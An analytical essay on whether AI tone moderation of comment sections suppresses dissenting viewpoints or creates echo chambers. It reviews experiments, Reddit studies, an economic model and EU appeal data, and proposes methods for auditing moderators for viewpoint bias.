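The analysis covers 355 Americans who discussed abortion, climate change or immigration on a mock social media site. The opening posts usually opposed the participant's own opinion, and participants knew that the other users were AI agents. For about half of the participants, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each comment as humble, neutral or arrogant before it appeared. Humble comments appeared unchanged. For neutral and arrogant comments, the model suggested how to make the comment humbler, and the participant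 could post the original, accept the suggestion or write something in between.

The suggestions raised the average humility score by about 0.25, on a scale where an arrogant comment scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a humble one 1. This is equivalent to one comment in four moving up a category. People who received suggestions posted about as many comments as those who did not. The result is encouraging, but the classifier that triggered the suggestions also scored the final comments, and GPT-4.1 was used for both the classifier and the suggestions. People may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4.1 classifies as humble.

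Of the 175 participants who could receive a suggestion, 170 received at least one. Neutral comments also triggered suggestions, and in the researchers' tests the classifier mistook about 40% of humble posts for neutral ones.

Some of the sample posts show how a request for humility can affect content. The neutral example makes a factual allegation, serious if true, that election workers left ballots unattended in a hotel lobby. A writer who made it in this experiment would have received advice on sounding humbler, when it would have been more useful to ask how they knew. An example of arrogance includes the prediction that something is "NEVER going to happen". Removing the capitals would not change the prediction, but replacing "never" with "perhaps not" would make it less certain.

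D'Alonzo and colleagues asked participants for their opinions beforehand and kept both the intended and the posted comments, so they had most of the data needed to check whether each position survived. Their main results instead compare humility and the number of comments. They don't report what share of the flagged comments participants posted unchanged, or whether the suggestions made different people's comments more alike.

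A milder restatement can lose the author's point. When Habibi and colleagues had a language model detoxify tweets, some of the rewrites lost the original accusation. Rewriting might also make different views sound alike. If a hundred people object to a high-street plan for different reasons and accept suggestions from the same model, they might end up with similar sentences about "balancing the needs of everyone". Readers could then miss that the objectors had different reasons.

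D'Alonzo and colleagues raise another possible drawback. Participants who had rated themselves as humbler at the start also tended to write humbler comments, and critics might say that making such people even humbler would leave more room for arrogant and extreme voices. The researchers don't share this view of political debate, but they think it is worth investigating.

Suggestions to soften comments could weaken one viewpoint more than others if its supporters accepted more of them. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that when people spoke up, they often adjusted what they said towards the group's norms, so outnumbered commenters might accept a cautious rewording more readily. Suppose a page has 100 dissenting comments and 900 mainstream ones, all of which make confident predictions. If half of the dissenters and a tenth of the others change "will" to "might", 50 confident dissenting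 comments and 810 confident mainstream ones remain. Dissenters would still write 10% of the comments, but their share of the confident predictions would fall from 10% to under 6%.

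## Does moderation of tone produce echo chambers?

If a comment page loses some of its dissent, or keeps it only in vaguer words, readers get a narrower picture of what the town thinks. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that the two problems in his title have different causes and cures, and that calling this result an echo chamber, as many people would, confuses them.

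In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics. The friends are intelligent and reliable and keep this person up to date on opera, but the person might not notice the country sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to the missing evidence can burst a bubble but strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that children were being held captive in a pizza restaurant. When an armed believer searched the place and found no children, members of the forum that had spread the theory decided he was a paid actor.

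By these definitions, a tone check alone can produce only a bubble. If the newspaper's software removed every comment about shops that depend on drivers, supporters of the closure might never see that argument online, but they would still have no reason to dismiss it when a shopkeeper made it in person.

A bubble can still make people overconfident, because filtering keeps exposing them to others who agree with them. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to a reader who treats each extra copy of the same newspaper as new confirmation of its headline.

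Many studies of "echo chambers" measure only who hears whom. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) calls echo chambers dominant in Reddit's Brexit discussions because nearly 40% of interactions were between like-minded users. In Nguyen's terms, that is evidence of a bubble, and only a partial one, since most interactions were not between like-minded users. It doesn't show whether either side trusted the other.

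### How a blocked comment could create distrust

Nguyen describes a "disagreement-reinforcement mechanism", in which a group's leaders predict what outsiders will do and gain trust when it happens. For example, a campaigner might tell opponents of the high-street plan, "The newspaper will call you hostile to bury your objections." The next day the software rejects an opponent's comment for negative tone. The campaigner looks perceptive, and if the newspaper later publishes traffic figures that favour the closure, the group has a reason to ignore them.

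The distrust can be rational. Suppose a commenter thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the newspaper censors opponents, and expects a censor to block half of their comments and a fair moderator to block a tenth. After one block, the commenter should put the chance of censorship at 56%, and after two in a row at 86%. A clear explanation that points to an insult in the comment could reverse that conclusion.

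Visible moderation could also lead the majority to distrust dissenters. If the page shows "removed for hostility" where many objections used to be, people in the majority may conclude that dissenters are unpleasant and have no arguments. Silent removal would also hide the objections, but it wouldn't discredit the people who made them.

Members of an echo chamber distrust outsiders in general and trust insiders unusually highly, which goes well beyond distrusting one newspaper. Nguyen thinks that people probably set up or maintain most echo chambers on purpose, because they are useful for gaining power. If software blocks comments, somebody usually still has to present the blocking as a reason to distrust outsiders before an echo chamber forms.

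There is little evidence on whether moderating tone produces echo chambers. Earlier research on Reddit found that people often blame removals on their unpopular opinions or on the moderators' politics, when they may have broken a rule. *From Governance Grievance to White Nationalism* (2026) examines Reddit communities that formed in protest against the site's moderation, such as r/DeclineIntoCensorship. These communities frequently expressed white nationalist ideology, often without connecting it to criticism of Reddit. Shared resentment of moderation can evidently bring people together, but many of them may have held white nationalist beliefs before any moderator removed their posts.

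A University of Florida study of Reddit users suggests that removing posts can improve how people behave. After a removal, people broke fewer rules and wrote posts that earned more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. These results are only about behaviour, and people can comply with a moderator they distrust. Still, the results make it doubtful that visible removal usually turns people against a site.

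### What human moderators removed on Reddit

The best-known study linking moderation to echo chambers examines human moderators rather than software. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, studied the ordinary users who moderate subreddits, Reddit's separate forums. They estimated the political leanings of moderators and commenters and compared these with the moderators' decisions. The data covered more than a hundred communities and included removed comments from 1.2 million users. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, puts the total at more than 600 million comments.

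Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. On a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Bias depends on whether each moderator treats opponents' comments more harshly, so this four-point gap does not measure it. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, an interview with Godfrey (2024), Huang says that biased moderation "is not limited to any one side".

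Any test of this kind has to account for tone, because people are often ruder to opponents. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) also found this on social issues, where comments between people with the same ideology were 5% to 9% less toxic than chance would predict.

Huang and colleagues also matched users who had lost comments with similar users who had not. After a removal, people posted less about politics in the same forum. This is fairly good evidence that removal discourages the person affected, though matching cannot rule out every difference between users, such as whether one was already losing patience with the forum.

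The finding about echo chambers comes from a simulation that compared discussions with and without politically biased removals. The bias made echo chambers more intense, but in this study an echo chamber means a place where opinions are alike and opposing views are scarce, which Nguyen would call a bubble.

How far the results apply to AI is uncertain. A language model does not belong to a party or have friends in the forum, but it can learn a similar preference if a company trains it on biased human decisions. Shen and colleagues' knitting group shows that human moderators can treat a minority unequally while removing too little to change the discussion much.

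### A neutral moderator in Bao and Liu's model

In the economic model in *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025), a moderator that removes only toxic posts, and never makes a mistake, can still lead calm members of the minority to write less.

In the model, a share ½ + δ of users hold the majority view and the other ½ − δ hold the minority view, so δ is 0.4 on a page with 10% dissenters. Each user is also permanently either toxic or calm. Users can each write one post and read others' posts.

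Readers dislike posts that oppose their view and posts that are toxic. A number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to viewpoint, and the remaining 1 − α is the weight they give to tone. An opposing post lowers a reader's enjoyment by α, a toxic one lowers it by 1 − α, and a random amount between −1 and 1 allows for individual taste. The reader "likes" a post if the total is at least 0 and "dislikes" it if the total is −½ or less. Dislikes include every hostile reaction, such as an angry reply. If readers care equally about viewpoint and tone (α = 0.5), they react like this:

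| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, same view as the reader | 50% | 25% |
| Calm, opposing view | 25% | 50% |
| Toxic, same view | 25% | 50% |
| Toxic, opposing view | 0% | 75% |

Before writing, users estimate what they will get out of it:

benefit = S × R × (likes + ω × dislikes) + personal motivation.

S is the chance that the post survives moderation, which is 1 for calm posts and lower for toxic ones. R is the post's reach, which falls as the number of published posts rises, because they compete for attention. The number ω, between −1 and 0, is the weight of a dislike relative to a like, so at −1 one dislike cancels out one like. Personal motivation is random, and people write if the total benefit is above zero.

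When the moderator removes toxic posts, each calm post faces less competition and reaches more readers. This encourages writers who expect a friendly reception and discourages those who expect a hostile one. With 10% dissenters, α = 0.5 and ω = −1, a calm dissenter expects 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.25) + 0.9 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.2, while a calm member of the majority expects +0.2. The extra readers increase both the dissenter's expected loss and the majority member's expected gain.

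Moderation makes the minority's calm users write less when

α > (2 + ω) / [(1 + 2δ)(1 − ω)].

Readers must care enough about viewpoint that a dissenter who posts calmly can expect more hurt from dislikes than pleasure from likes. The smaller the minority and the more dislikes hurt, the less partisan readers need to be. With ω = −1, the partisanship threshold is 0.5 when the two sides are equal in size and about 0.28 when dissenters make up 10%.

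The majority's limit has 1 − 2δ in place of 1 + 2δ. If α is above both limits, calm users on both sides write less, and if it is below both, they write more. With 10% dissenters and ω = −1, the majority's limit is 2.5, which α can never reach, so moderation always encourages the majority.

Bao and Liu prove the direction of the effect, and their model can also be used to calculate its size. Suppose 10% of users are dissenters, α = 0.5, ω = −1, a fifth of the users on each side are toxic, and the moderator removes all the toxic users' posts. The model's equations imply that the share of calm dissenters who write falls from 45.1% to 44.4%, while the share of calm majority users who write rises from 54.9% to 55.6%. Dissenters' share of the calm posts falls from 8.4% to 8.1%. Even if readers cared only about viewpoint (α = 1), it would fall from 6.6% to 6.0%. In both cases, most of the gap between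 dissenters' share of calm posts and their 10% share of users existed before moderation, because dissenters already expected a hostile reception.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The model's moderator acts on posts but not on reactions to them. That may suit a social network where the main risk is a flood of dislikes, but a newspaper's tone check would also screen angry replies to dissenters. Bao and Liu acknowledge that moderating reactions would be similar to making dislikes hurt less, but say their mechanism would still work under suitable conditions. Those conditions could be hard to meet. If screening replies changed ω from −1 to −0.2, the limit on the page with 10% dissenters would rise from 0.28 to 0.83, and moderation would then encourage calm dissenters to write when α = 0.5.

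The model also leaves out the main argument for moderation, which is that toxic posts frighten or disgust some people into silence. In the model, other people's toxic posts take up readers' attention but don't silence anyone. A model that included the silencing effect could easily show that removing abuse brings dissenters back.

The effect of moderation also depends on how many readers have no strong view. In one extension of the model, some users care only about tone. In the example with α = 0.5 and ω = −1, where dissenters are only a tenth of the users who take sides, moderation would encourage calm writers on both sides if users who care only about tone made up more than about 44% of all users. Many readers of an article about a high street probably have no firm opinion, while readers of an article about abortion usually do.

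In another extension of the model, the platform shows posts mainly to people who already agree with them. This protects minority writers from hostility but shrinks their audience, and under lax moderation it also leads toxic members of the minority to post more. The main result holds in versions where toxic users enjoy attacks on the other side or enjoy being disliked.

The model has not been tested against data. Bao and Liu cite two events as motivation, Reddit's 2020 ban of toxic communities and the rise in hate speech after Twitter relaxed its rules in 2022. Neither is evidence that wider reach silenced a calm minority. Bao and Liu predict that stricter moderation will reduce the minority's posting more sharply than the majority's when their posts are of equal quality. A site could test this by introducing a tone check on randomly chosen articles and counting calm submissions from each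 side.

### Do outnumbered people fall silent?

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet because they fear isolation. Others then hear their opinion less often, so it seems even less popular and more of its supporters keep quiet. Moderation could start this "spiral of silence" by making a view look rarer than it is.

Bao and Liu use the term "spiral of silence" for a different mechanism. In their model, the minority writes less because it expects more dislikes than likes. The sizes of the two groups are fixed, so the minority's silence doesn't make anyone feel more outnumbered later, and no real spiral develops.

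Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political subreddits. They used a language model to suggest contentious topics, such as affirmative action, and checked with members that the topics suited the forums. Participants chose the opinion they agreed with, estimated whether most of the forum shared it, and said how likely they would be to post it if nobody else had. The analysis covered 439 answers from 58 people and excluded opinions that participants thought the forum should not allow.

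People were likely to post in 27.9% of cases when they believed they were in the minority, and in about half when they believed they were in the majority (the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%). The gap was smaller for upvoting, at 65.4% in the minority and 83.0% in the majority. That fits the theory, since upvotes are anonymous and don't risk isolation. Upvotes can therefore reveal some support for dissent that comments don't.

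Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to post minority opinions in forums where moderators removed more submissions, the opposite of what they had expected. Removal rates ranged from 16.0% on r/conspiracy to 41.5% on r/changemyview. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, willingness to post a minority opinion was about 0.27 points lower on a seven-point scale, while willingness to post a majority opinion was almost the same. People were more willing to post minority opinions in forums whose members seemed more diverse.

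This is the strongest support for Bao and Liu's prediction in any of these studies, but it is still weak. The twelve forums differ in many ways besides their removal rates, and members may not know those rates. Those who do may fear the moderators rather than the other members. The answers are also about imagined posts, although Wang and colleagues' survey likewise found that people with less support from their audience said they spoke up less.

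Other findings count against a strong version of the spiral of silence theory. Participants were more willing to post minority opinions than majority ones about the ethics of drone warfare. A personality measure of how readily people censor themselves did not significantly predict whether they would post. Noelle-Neumann herself recognised that a "hard core" keeps talking when outnumbered.

The theory also predicts that the minority will speak less over time, which a single survey cannot show. Rizoiu and colleagues followed Brexit discussions across 27 political periods and found that people who stayed active differed from those who dropped out in their level of engagement, not in which side they took. If a spiral had been driving out one camp, its members should have dropped out faster. Outnumbered people seem less willing to speak, but the evidence that their silence leads to more silence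 is much weaker.

### Does removing insults bring more people in?

Insults may silence more people than moderation does. If so, a tone check could widen the range of people who comment even if it removes dissenting comments at a higher rate. On the page of 10,000 comments, a perfect judge of tone cut the dissenting share from 10% to about 9%. If the calmer page attracted 100 extra dissenting comments, the share would return to 10%. But if only one in ten newcomers dissented, as among the existing commenters, the page would gain dissenting comments while their share stayed close to 9%.

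People seem to avoid rude discussions. *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) reports a preregistered survey experiment in Japan, set in the conflict between supporters and opponents of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's cabinet. Incivility made participants less willing to see political comments. Reading is a step towards taking part, but the experiment did not test whether politeness would have led anyone to write.

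In the best-known field experiment on participation, published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias tested the effect of displaying the rules on r/science, Reddit's large science forum. The rules appeared at the top of some discussions, chosen at random from a total of 2,190. In those discussions, newcomers were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and about 70% more of them took part. The increase in participation is impressive because displaying the rules could easily have made the forum look strict and put people off. But the experiment didn't test removing comments, and its results may not apply to forums on other subjects. More newcomers also don't necessarily bring more viewpoints.

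In one newer experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people spent less time on feeds without toxic content, which suggests that civility doesn't always make a discussion more popular. Another, described in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), randomly showed roughly a million Facebook users posts with no comments, one or more supportive comments, one or more opposing comments, or one comment of each kind. The effects varied with the political leaning of the area. This design isolates the effect of which side the visible comments take, but it did not vary their tone. Testing moderation properly would require changing the tone and then counting the viewpoints of the people who join in.

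Zhao and colleagues cite an older study by Wise and colleagues in which people were more willing to join a moderated political community than an unmoderated one. Their own finding about removal rates points the other way. Both could be true if some moderation reassures people but heavy moderation worries them. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a pattern, but the evidence for it was not statistically significant.

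After The New York Times introduced AI moderation, the increase in comments came mostly from people who already commented often. That would be surprising if civility had mainly encouraged timid readers to comment. But the newspaper had moderated every comment before the change, so its readers were not used to an unmoderated page.

### People who leave for other sites

A commenter who feels unwelcome can also go elsewhere. If a quarter of the dissenters left the page of 10,000 comments and everyone wrote equally often, the dissenting share would fall from 10% to 7.7%. Dissenters who moved to a new site for opponents of the closure would see a far greater change, from nine in ten comments opposing their view on the newspaper's page to almost none.

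*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) argues that excessive moderation can make some users feel unwelcome and turn a whole site into a "network-wide echo chamber". It gives left-leaning Reddit and right-leaning Gab as examples, but doesn't present moderation as the only cause. This is an argument about what could happen, and people also sort themselves without moderators. In *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues found that people who discuss guns on Reddit are pushed out of hostile communities and drawn to like-minded ones. Participants thought moderation could help the opposing camps talk to each other, but Magu and colleagues concluded that moderators needed different tools.

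The best measurements come from bans on whole communities. In 2020 Reddit closed many forums in the "Great Ban". *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) tracked nearly 34,000 people who had used 15 of them, through 53 million comments. It found that 15.6% of these users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, although a small group became much more toxic.

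Even after losing an entire community, more than four in five people stayed. A commenter who loses one remark about a high street has less reason to leave, though constant rejections could give them more. Those who stay may also encounter people they disagree with more often than before. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (2025) found that users of banned far-right-aligned communities moved towards conservative subreddits during the 2016 election and continued to influence discussion there. These users did not retreat into a sealed group, though the result is mixed for anyone who hoped to isolate them.

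### From a flag to an echo chamber

A tone check would produce an echo chamber only if it removed one side's comments more often, discouraged the people who wrote them or drove them away, and left the people on one side distrusting outsiders in general. There is reasonable evidence that one side can lose more comments and that people post less about politics after a comment is removed, but the evidence of discouragement comes from human moderation. The only evidence that calm onlookers from the minority then stop speaking up is a theoretical model and a correlation across twelve forums. People do leave after large bans, but nobody has shown that they commonly leave after individual rejections.

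The step to distrust has the least support. None of these studies measured people's trust in opponents before and after a moderator blocked their comments, and without a loss of trust, a group is in a bubble rather than an echo chamber. Removing insults could also counteract every step, by keeping targets of abuse in the discussion and giving the two sides fewer reasons to despise each other. A tone check could plausibly make a page's opinions somewhat more alike, but on present evidence, the claim that it produces echo chambers in Nguyen's sense is speculation.

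## How can a site find out whether its moderator suppresses viewpoints, and what reduces the harm?

A site can test its own moderator much more thoroughly than outside researchers can, because it has the rejected comments. The site needs to run several tests, since a moderator that passes one can still fail another.

### Records and labels

A site first has to keep every submission, including drafts that people changed or withdrew after a warning. For each one, it should also record the score, the threshold, the reason shown to the author, and the version of the model and prompt, since changing any of these can change the verdicts.

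Next, people label a random sample of the submissions for viewpoint and tone without seeing the software's verdicts, because someone who knows that the software flagged a comment may look for rudeness in it. The sample has to include published comments as well as rejected ones. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, took this approach when they checked how well GPT-4.1 had matched passages from platforms' rules to the categories of an EU database. Their annotator, who could not see the model's answers, read 60 passages the model had put in a category and 15 it had not. Reading only the 60 would have revealed wrong matches but no missed ones. With a single annotator, they could not measure how often annotators agree, so they treated the exercise as a sanity check. The newspaper should have at least two people assign each label.

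Tone is harder to label, because raters who dislike an opinion may find its wording ruder. The newspaper can recruit tone raters from both sides and test them by showing half of them the original comments and the other half copies with the position reversed. If the raters find "Closing the street would be crazy" ruder than "Keeping cars here would be crazy", their labels are biased too.

### Comparing comments of equal tone

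On the page of 10,000 comments, a perfect judge of tone and a biased one could each remove 150 dissenting and 450 mainstream comments. A site can tell them apart by looking at removals of calm and heated comments separately.

| | Calm dissenting comments removed | Calm mainstream comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0 of 850 | 0 of 8,550 |
| Biased judge | 100 of 950 (10.5%) | 0 of 8,550 |

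This comparison shows mistakes that fall on one side, but not the unequal burden when one side is angrier. That burden appears in the overall removal rates, which are 15% for one side and 5% for the other under both judges, so the newspaper should publish both sets of figures.

Crude labels can also mislead. If "heated" covers everything from "this is idiotic" to a threat, the moderator may penalise one side's heated comments more often because they include more threats. If the raters count pessimism as bad tone, a negativity check that penalises opponents of the closure will seem fair, because their predictions of harm will be labelled "negative". The raters should therefore judge only rudeness.

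### How many comments are enough?

Suppose the software really flags 6% of calm dissenting comments and 4% of calm mainstream ones. The newspaper wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The number of comments it needs from each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The term in square brackets is 0.0948 and the squared gap between the rates is 0.0004, so n is about 1,860 comments per group, or 3,720 in total. If two people label each comment's viewpoint and two others label its tone, at 20 seconds a label, the work takes about 83 hours.

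Collecting enough dissenting comments may be harder than reading them. If a tenth of submissions dissent and 85% of those are calm, the newspaper needs about 22,000 submissions to get 1,860 calm dissenting comments. About 1,190 would be enough if it labelled nine mainstream comments for each dissenting one. Detecting a gap of one percentage point, such as 5.5% against 4.5%, would take about 7,450 comments from each side.

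The formula also assumes that the comments are independent, which they aren't if a few regulars wrote many of them. If each person contributes five comments and the verdicts on one person's comments have a correlation of 0.1, the number of comments needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, to about 2,600 from each side.

Matched-pair tests can need far fewer texts. Only pairs in which the software flags one comment and passes the other say anything about bias. If d is the share of such pairs,

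number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Comments that differ only in viewpoint usually get the same verdict, which reduces the number of pairs the newspaper needs. If the software flags only the dissenting comment in 2.5% of pairs and only the mainstream one in 0.5%, d is 3% and about 580 pairs are enough. If the two verdicts in a pair were unrelated, d would be about 9.5% and the newspaper would still need 1,860 pairs. The newspaper also doesn't have to wait for dissenters to write the comments.

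An editor can make matched pairs by reversing the position in real comments from both sides, so that any awkward rewriting affects both equally. If the moderator's verdicts differ within a pair, the cause is the viewpoint or the words needed to express it. The test misses other differences between the two sides' writing, such as dialect or the groups they mention. OpenAI's moderation service did much better on template sentences than on natural ones, so passing a matched-pair test isn't enough to show that a moderator treats viewpoints equally.

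A site that covers foreign affairs also has good reason to include pairs that criticise different governments in the same words. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used language models were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression, although it tested what models write rather than what they block.

### Publishing some borderline comments at random

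Neither comparison shows whether blocking a comment did any good. To find out, the newspaper could publish a random sample of the comments that score just above the threshold, excluding threats. If the calm dissenting comments in that sample provoke no more abuse than comments just below the threshold, the threshold is too strict. Readers' flags are a poor measure of this because an outnumbered commenter has more opponents who might flag the comment.

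Because the software blocks borderline comments at random, the newspaper can also measure whether blocking discourages authors, and it doesn't need to match similar users the way Huang and colleagues did on Reddit. Suppose 60% of authors comment again within a month if their borderline comment appears, and 50% if it doesn't. The newspaper would need about 385 authors in each group to detect that difference, and considerably more to compare dissenters with the mainstream. A small newspaper could need years to collect that many. It would also learn nothing about comments far above the threshold, and some rude comments would reach readers during the experiment.

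### Counting people who stay silent

A random release can measure how a block affects the blocked commenter, but not how it affects onlookers. To measure a chilling effect, the newspaper has to compare submissions before and after it introduces the check, preferably using similar articles without the check as a control. Suppose calm dissenting submissions fall from 100 a week to 80 on articles with the check, and from 100 to 95 on the others. The check then accounts for a fall of about 15 a week. If mainstream submissions fall by the same proportion, the check discourages everyone equally.

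This method misses some of the effect if readers who hear about the check become cautious everywhere on the site. It also cannot show why people stopped writing. To find out, the newspaper can survey readers, and it should include those who never comment. It might ask whether they decided against posting something in the past month, and what they thought would happen if they posted it. People often exaggerate such worries, so the answers are more useful for comparing the two sides than for estimating a total. Even the comparison assumes that both sides exaggerate equally.

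### Advice, overrides and filters set by readers

If the audit finds a gap, the simplest remedy is to ask commenters to reword heated comments instead of blocking them. Judging by Twitter's 2021 experiment with rewrite prompts, this would keep nearly all of the dissent on the page of 10,000 comments. But roughly 500 of the 600 heated comments would still be posted in about as offensive a form as before, and some of the people they insult would find that intolerable.

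If commenters had a limited right to override the software, it would still block some comments. *LLMs for online discussion moderation* suggests that people could get override points in several ways, including a weekly allowance, seniority, approval from readers, a gift from the host and cash. A commenter could also bet on a human moderator's decision, in which case the comment would appear at once and the commenter would get the stake back if they won. The host could see which comments people had spent points on and revise the prompt accordingly, so the overrides would provide a continuous audit that takes little effort. The paper gives no trial results for these proposals.

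How users get points would matter a great deal to dissenters. Using the like probabilities in Bao and Liu's model, a random reader on a page with 10% dissenters would like 27.5% of calm dissenting comments and 47.5% of calm mainstream ones. If points came from likes, dissenters would therefore earn them less than 60% as fast as mainstream commenters. Selling points for cash would favour the rich.

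A weekly or monthly allowance of overrides is fairer, but it still favors mainstream commenters. Suppose everyone posts 20 comments a month and gets one override, and the software flags 15% of dissenters' comments and 5% of other people's. A dissenter could override one of three flags, while a mainstream commenter could override the only one. Giving authors more overrides when a human moderator agrees with them would correct for this with few drawbacks.

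The same proposal's other option is to publish everything and let readers filter it. The software would rate each comment on qualities such as politeness, logic and charity, and the host would choose the default settings. Anyone could post without approval, but a comment hidden by default would lose about 90% of its audience if 90% of readers kept that default, so the safest default for dissent is to show everything. A negativity scale would be a bad idea at any setting, because readers could unknowingly use it to hide one side of the high-street debate.

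Filters would require little computation if the host defined the scales, because the software would rate each comment once. If readers could define their own scales, 10,000 comments and 5,000 readers could require 50 million ratings.

### Narrow rules and human appeals

A narrow rule such as "Do not insult other people" leaves the software less to interpret than "no divisive language" does, and so less room to penalise an opinion. Quoting the offending words in the rejection makes mistakes easier to see. If the newspaper's software quotes "only a fool", the author knows what to change. If it quotes "dead in a year", both author and editor can see that the software penalised the prediction. The Florida study of Reddit users offers some support, since people behaved better after a removal if they had received an explanation. However, some people will evade a narrow rule by writing malicious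 comments in polite language, and a language model can generate a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict.

An appeal to a human can correct a mistake that the explanation reveals. The best figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, gives users of larger platforms the right to appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39% of 45.3 million appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. In the same period, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 3,488 appeals from Tumblr users and rejected 3,935, a reversal rate of 47% excluding duplicates.

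These figures come from the companies and cover every kind of decision, not just those about tone. They also aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. None of them shows whether people with one viewpoint won their appeals more often than others.

Independent reviewers also overturn many removals. The Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about six social platforms, examined nearly 600 removals in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with 52% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). For harassment and bullying, the category closest to tone, it disagreed with 17 of 40, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%.

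But outside review is slow. The centre took 65 days on average, and an argument about the high street would be over by then. In about two thirds of its decisions on removed content, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Platforms don't have to follow its decisions, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether they do.

Appeals also help only those who use them. Suppose the biased judge blocks 100 calm dissenting comments, a third of the authors appeal, and a human reviewer restores 80% of those comments. About 27 return to the page and 73 stay blocked. A newspaper with a few hours of moderators' time would do better to use some of it to review blocked comments that nobody has appealed.

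### What European law would expose

The DSA text published by the Council of the EU requires services to enforce their rules objectively and with regard for freedom of expression. A service that restricts a comment for breaking its rules must send the author a statement of reasons that includes the rule, why the comment broke it, whether software made or prompted the decision, and how to challenge it. This applies to demotion as well as removal, so a site that knows how to contact the author generally can't hide a comment without telling them.

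Larger services must also publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. Online platforms must give people at least six months to appeal, and qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions, which software may not make alone. The law does not require services to break down any of these figures by viewpoint.

Most of these duties might not apply to the town newspaper. Small companies are exempt from the accuracy reports and the appeal system, and according to the law's introduction, a newspaper's comment section can be too minor a part of the service to count as an online platform. The newspaper would probably still have to explain its removals, because that duty applies to all hosting services. If a commenter withdraws a comment after a warning, there may be no restriction to explain, so a site that relied on warnings could lose a good deal of dissent without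 having to give any explanation.

Platforms also send their statements to a public database, which is enormous but poorly suited to an audit of viewpoints. It omits the moderated content to protect privacy, so if a platform removed one comment for the closure and one against it, the two entries could be identical. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked the database's format against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve, and found that its 35 fields fully answered four. Ranucci and colleagues cite research showing that the written explanations are often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms studied provided no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

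Even a very large dataset may not show whether moderation has changed. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found no meaningful change in moderation around the 2024 European Parliament elections. They could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing new or whether the database's structure had hidden what they did.

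The European Commission says that researchers now have unprecedented access to information about moderation, while Ranucci and colleagues say that the DSA's separate route for researchers has not proved reliable. Both may be right, since researchers had almost no access before.

### Recommendations from outside the law

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in July 2026, York and McSherry made eight recommendations. They say automation should help human moderators rather than replace them, and companies should disclose when they use it. Users should be able to add context to an appeal, and a person should decide the appeal promptly. They also want companies to assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results.

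One recommendation is that companies regularly test their systems for bias, especially in less widely used languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. Another is that they audit outside vendors, which is particularly useful advice for a newspaper that buys its tone check from one. The list of priorities for bias testing doesn't mention unpopular opinions, but an audit by viewpoint would fit the first recommendation.

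The last two are for governments, which should not require automated moderation or dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular speech. This is sensible because a government that could require "balanced" moderation could also define balance in its own favour.

An audit should always state what its error rates are percentages of. EFF cites leaked Meta documents according to which software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". EFF doesn't say whether this means that 77% of the deletions were wrong or, much worse, that 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts were deleted.

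In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, also calls for independent oversight and regular audits based on how the models actually perform. On October 1, the Board opened a consultation on the subject. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for advice on how to test and audit language models, when to pass a case to a person, how to prevent bias, and how to handle appeals.

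The advice may conflict. In its reply, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, stresses that hateful meaning is often hidden in codes, such as a juice-box emoji used to refer to Jews. Software that catches such codes has to assess what people mean as well as how they say it, which gives it more chances to misclassify an unpopular opinion as hateful. Testing the software on matched pairs of coded and innocent uses would help measure that risk.

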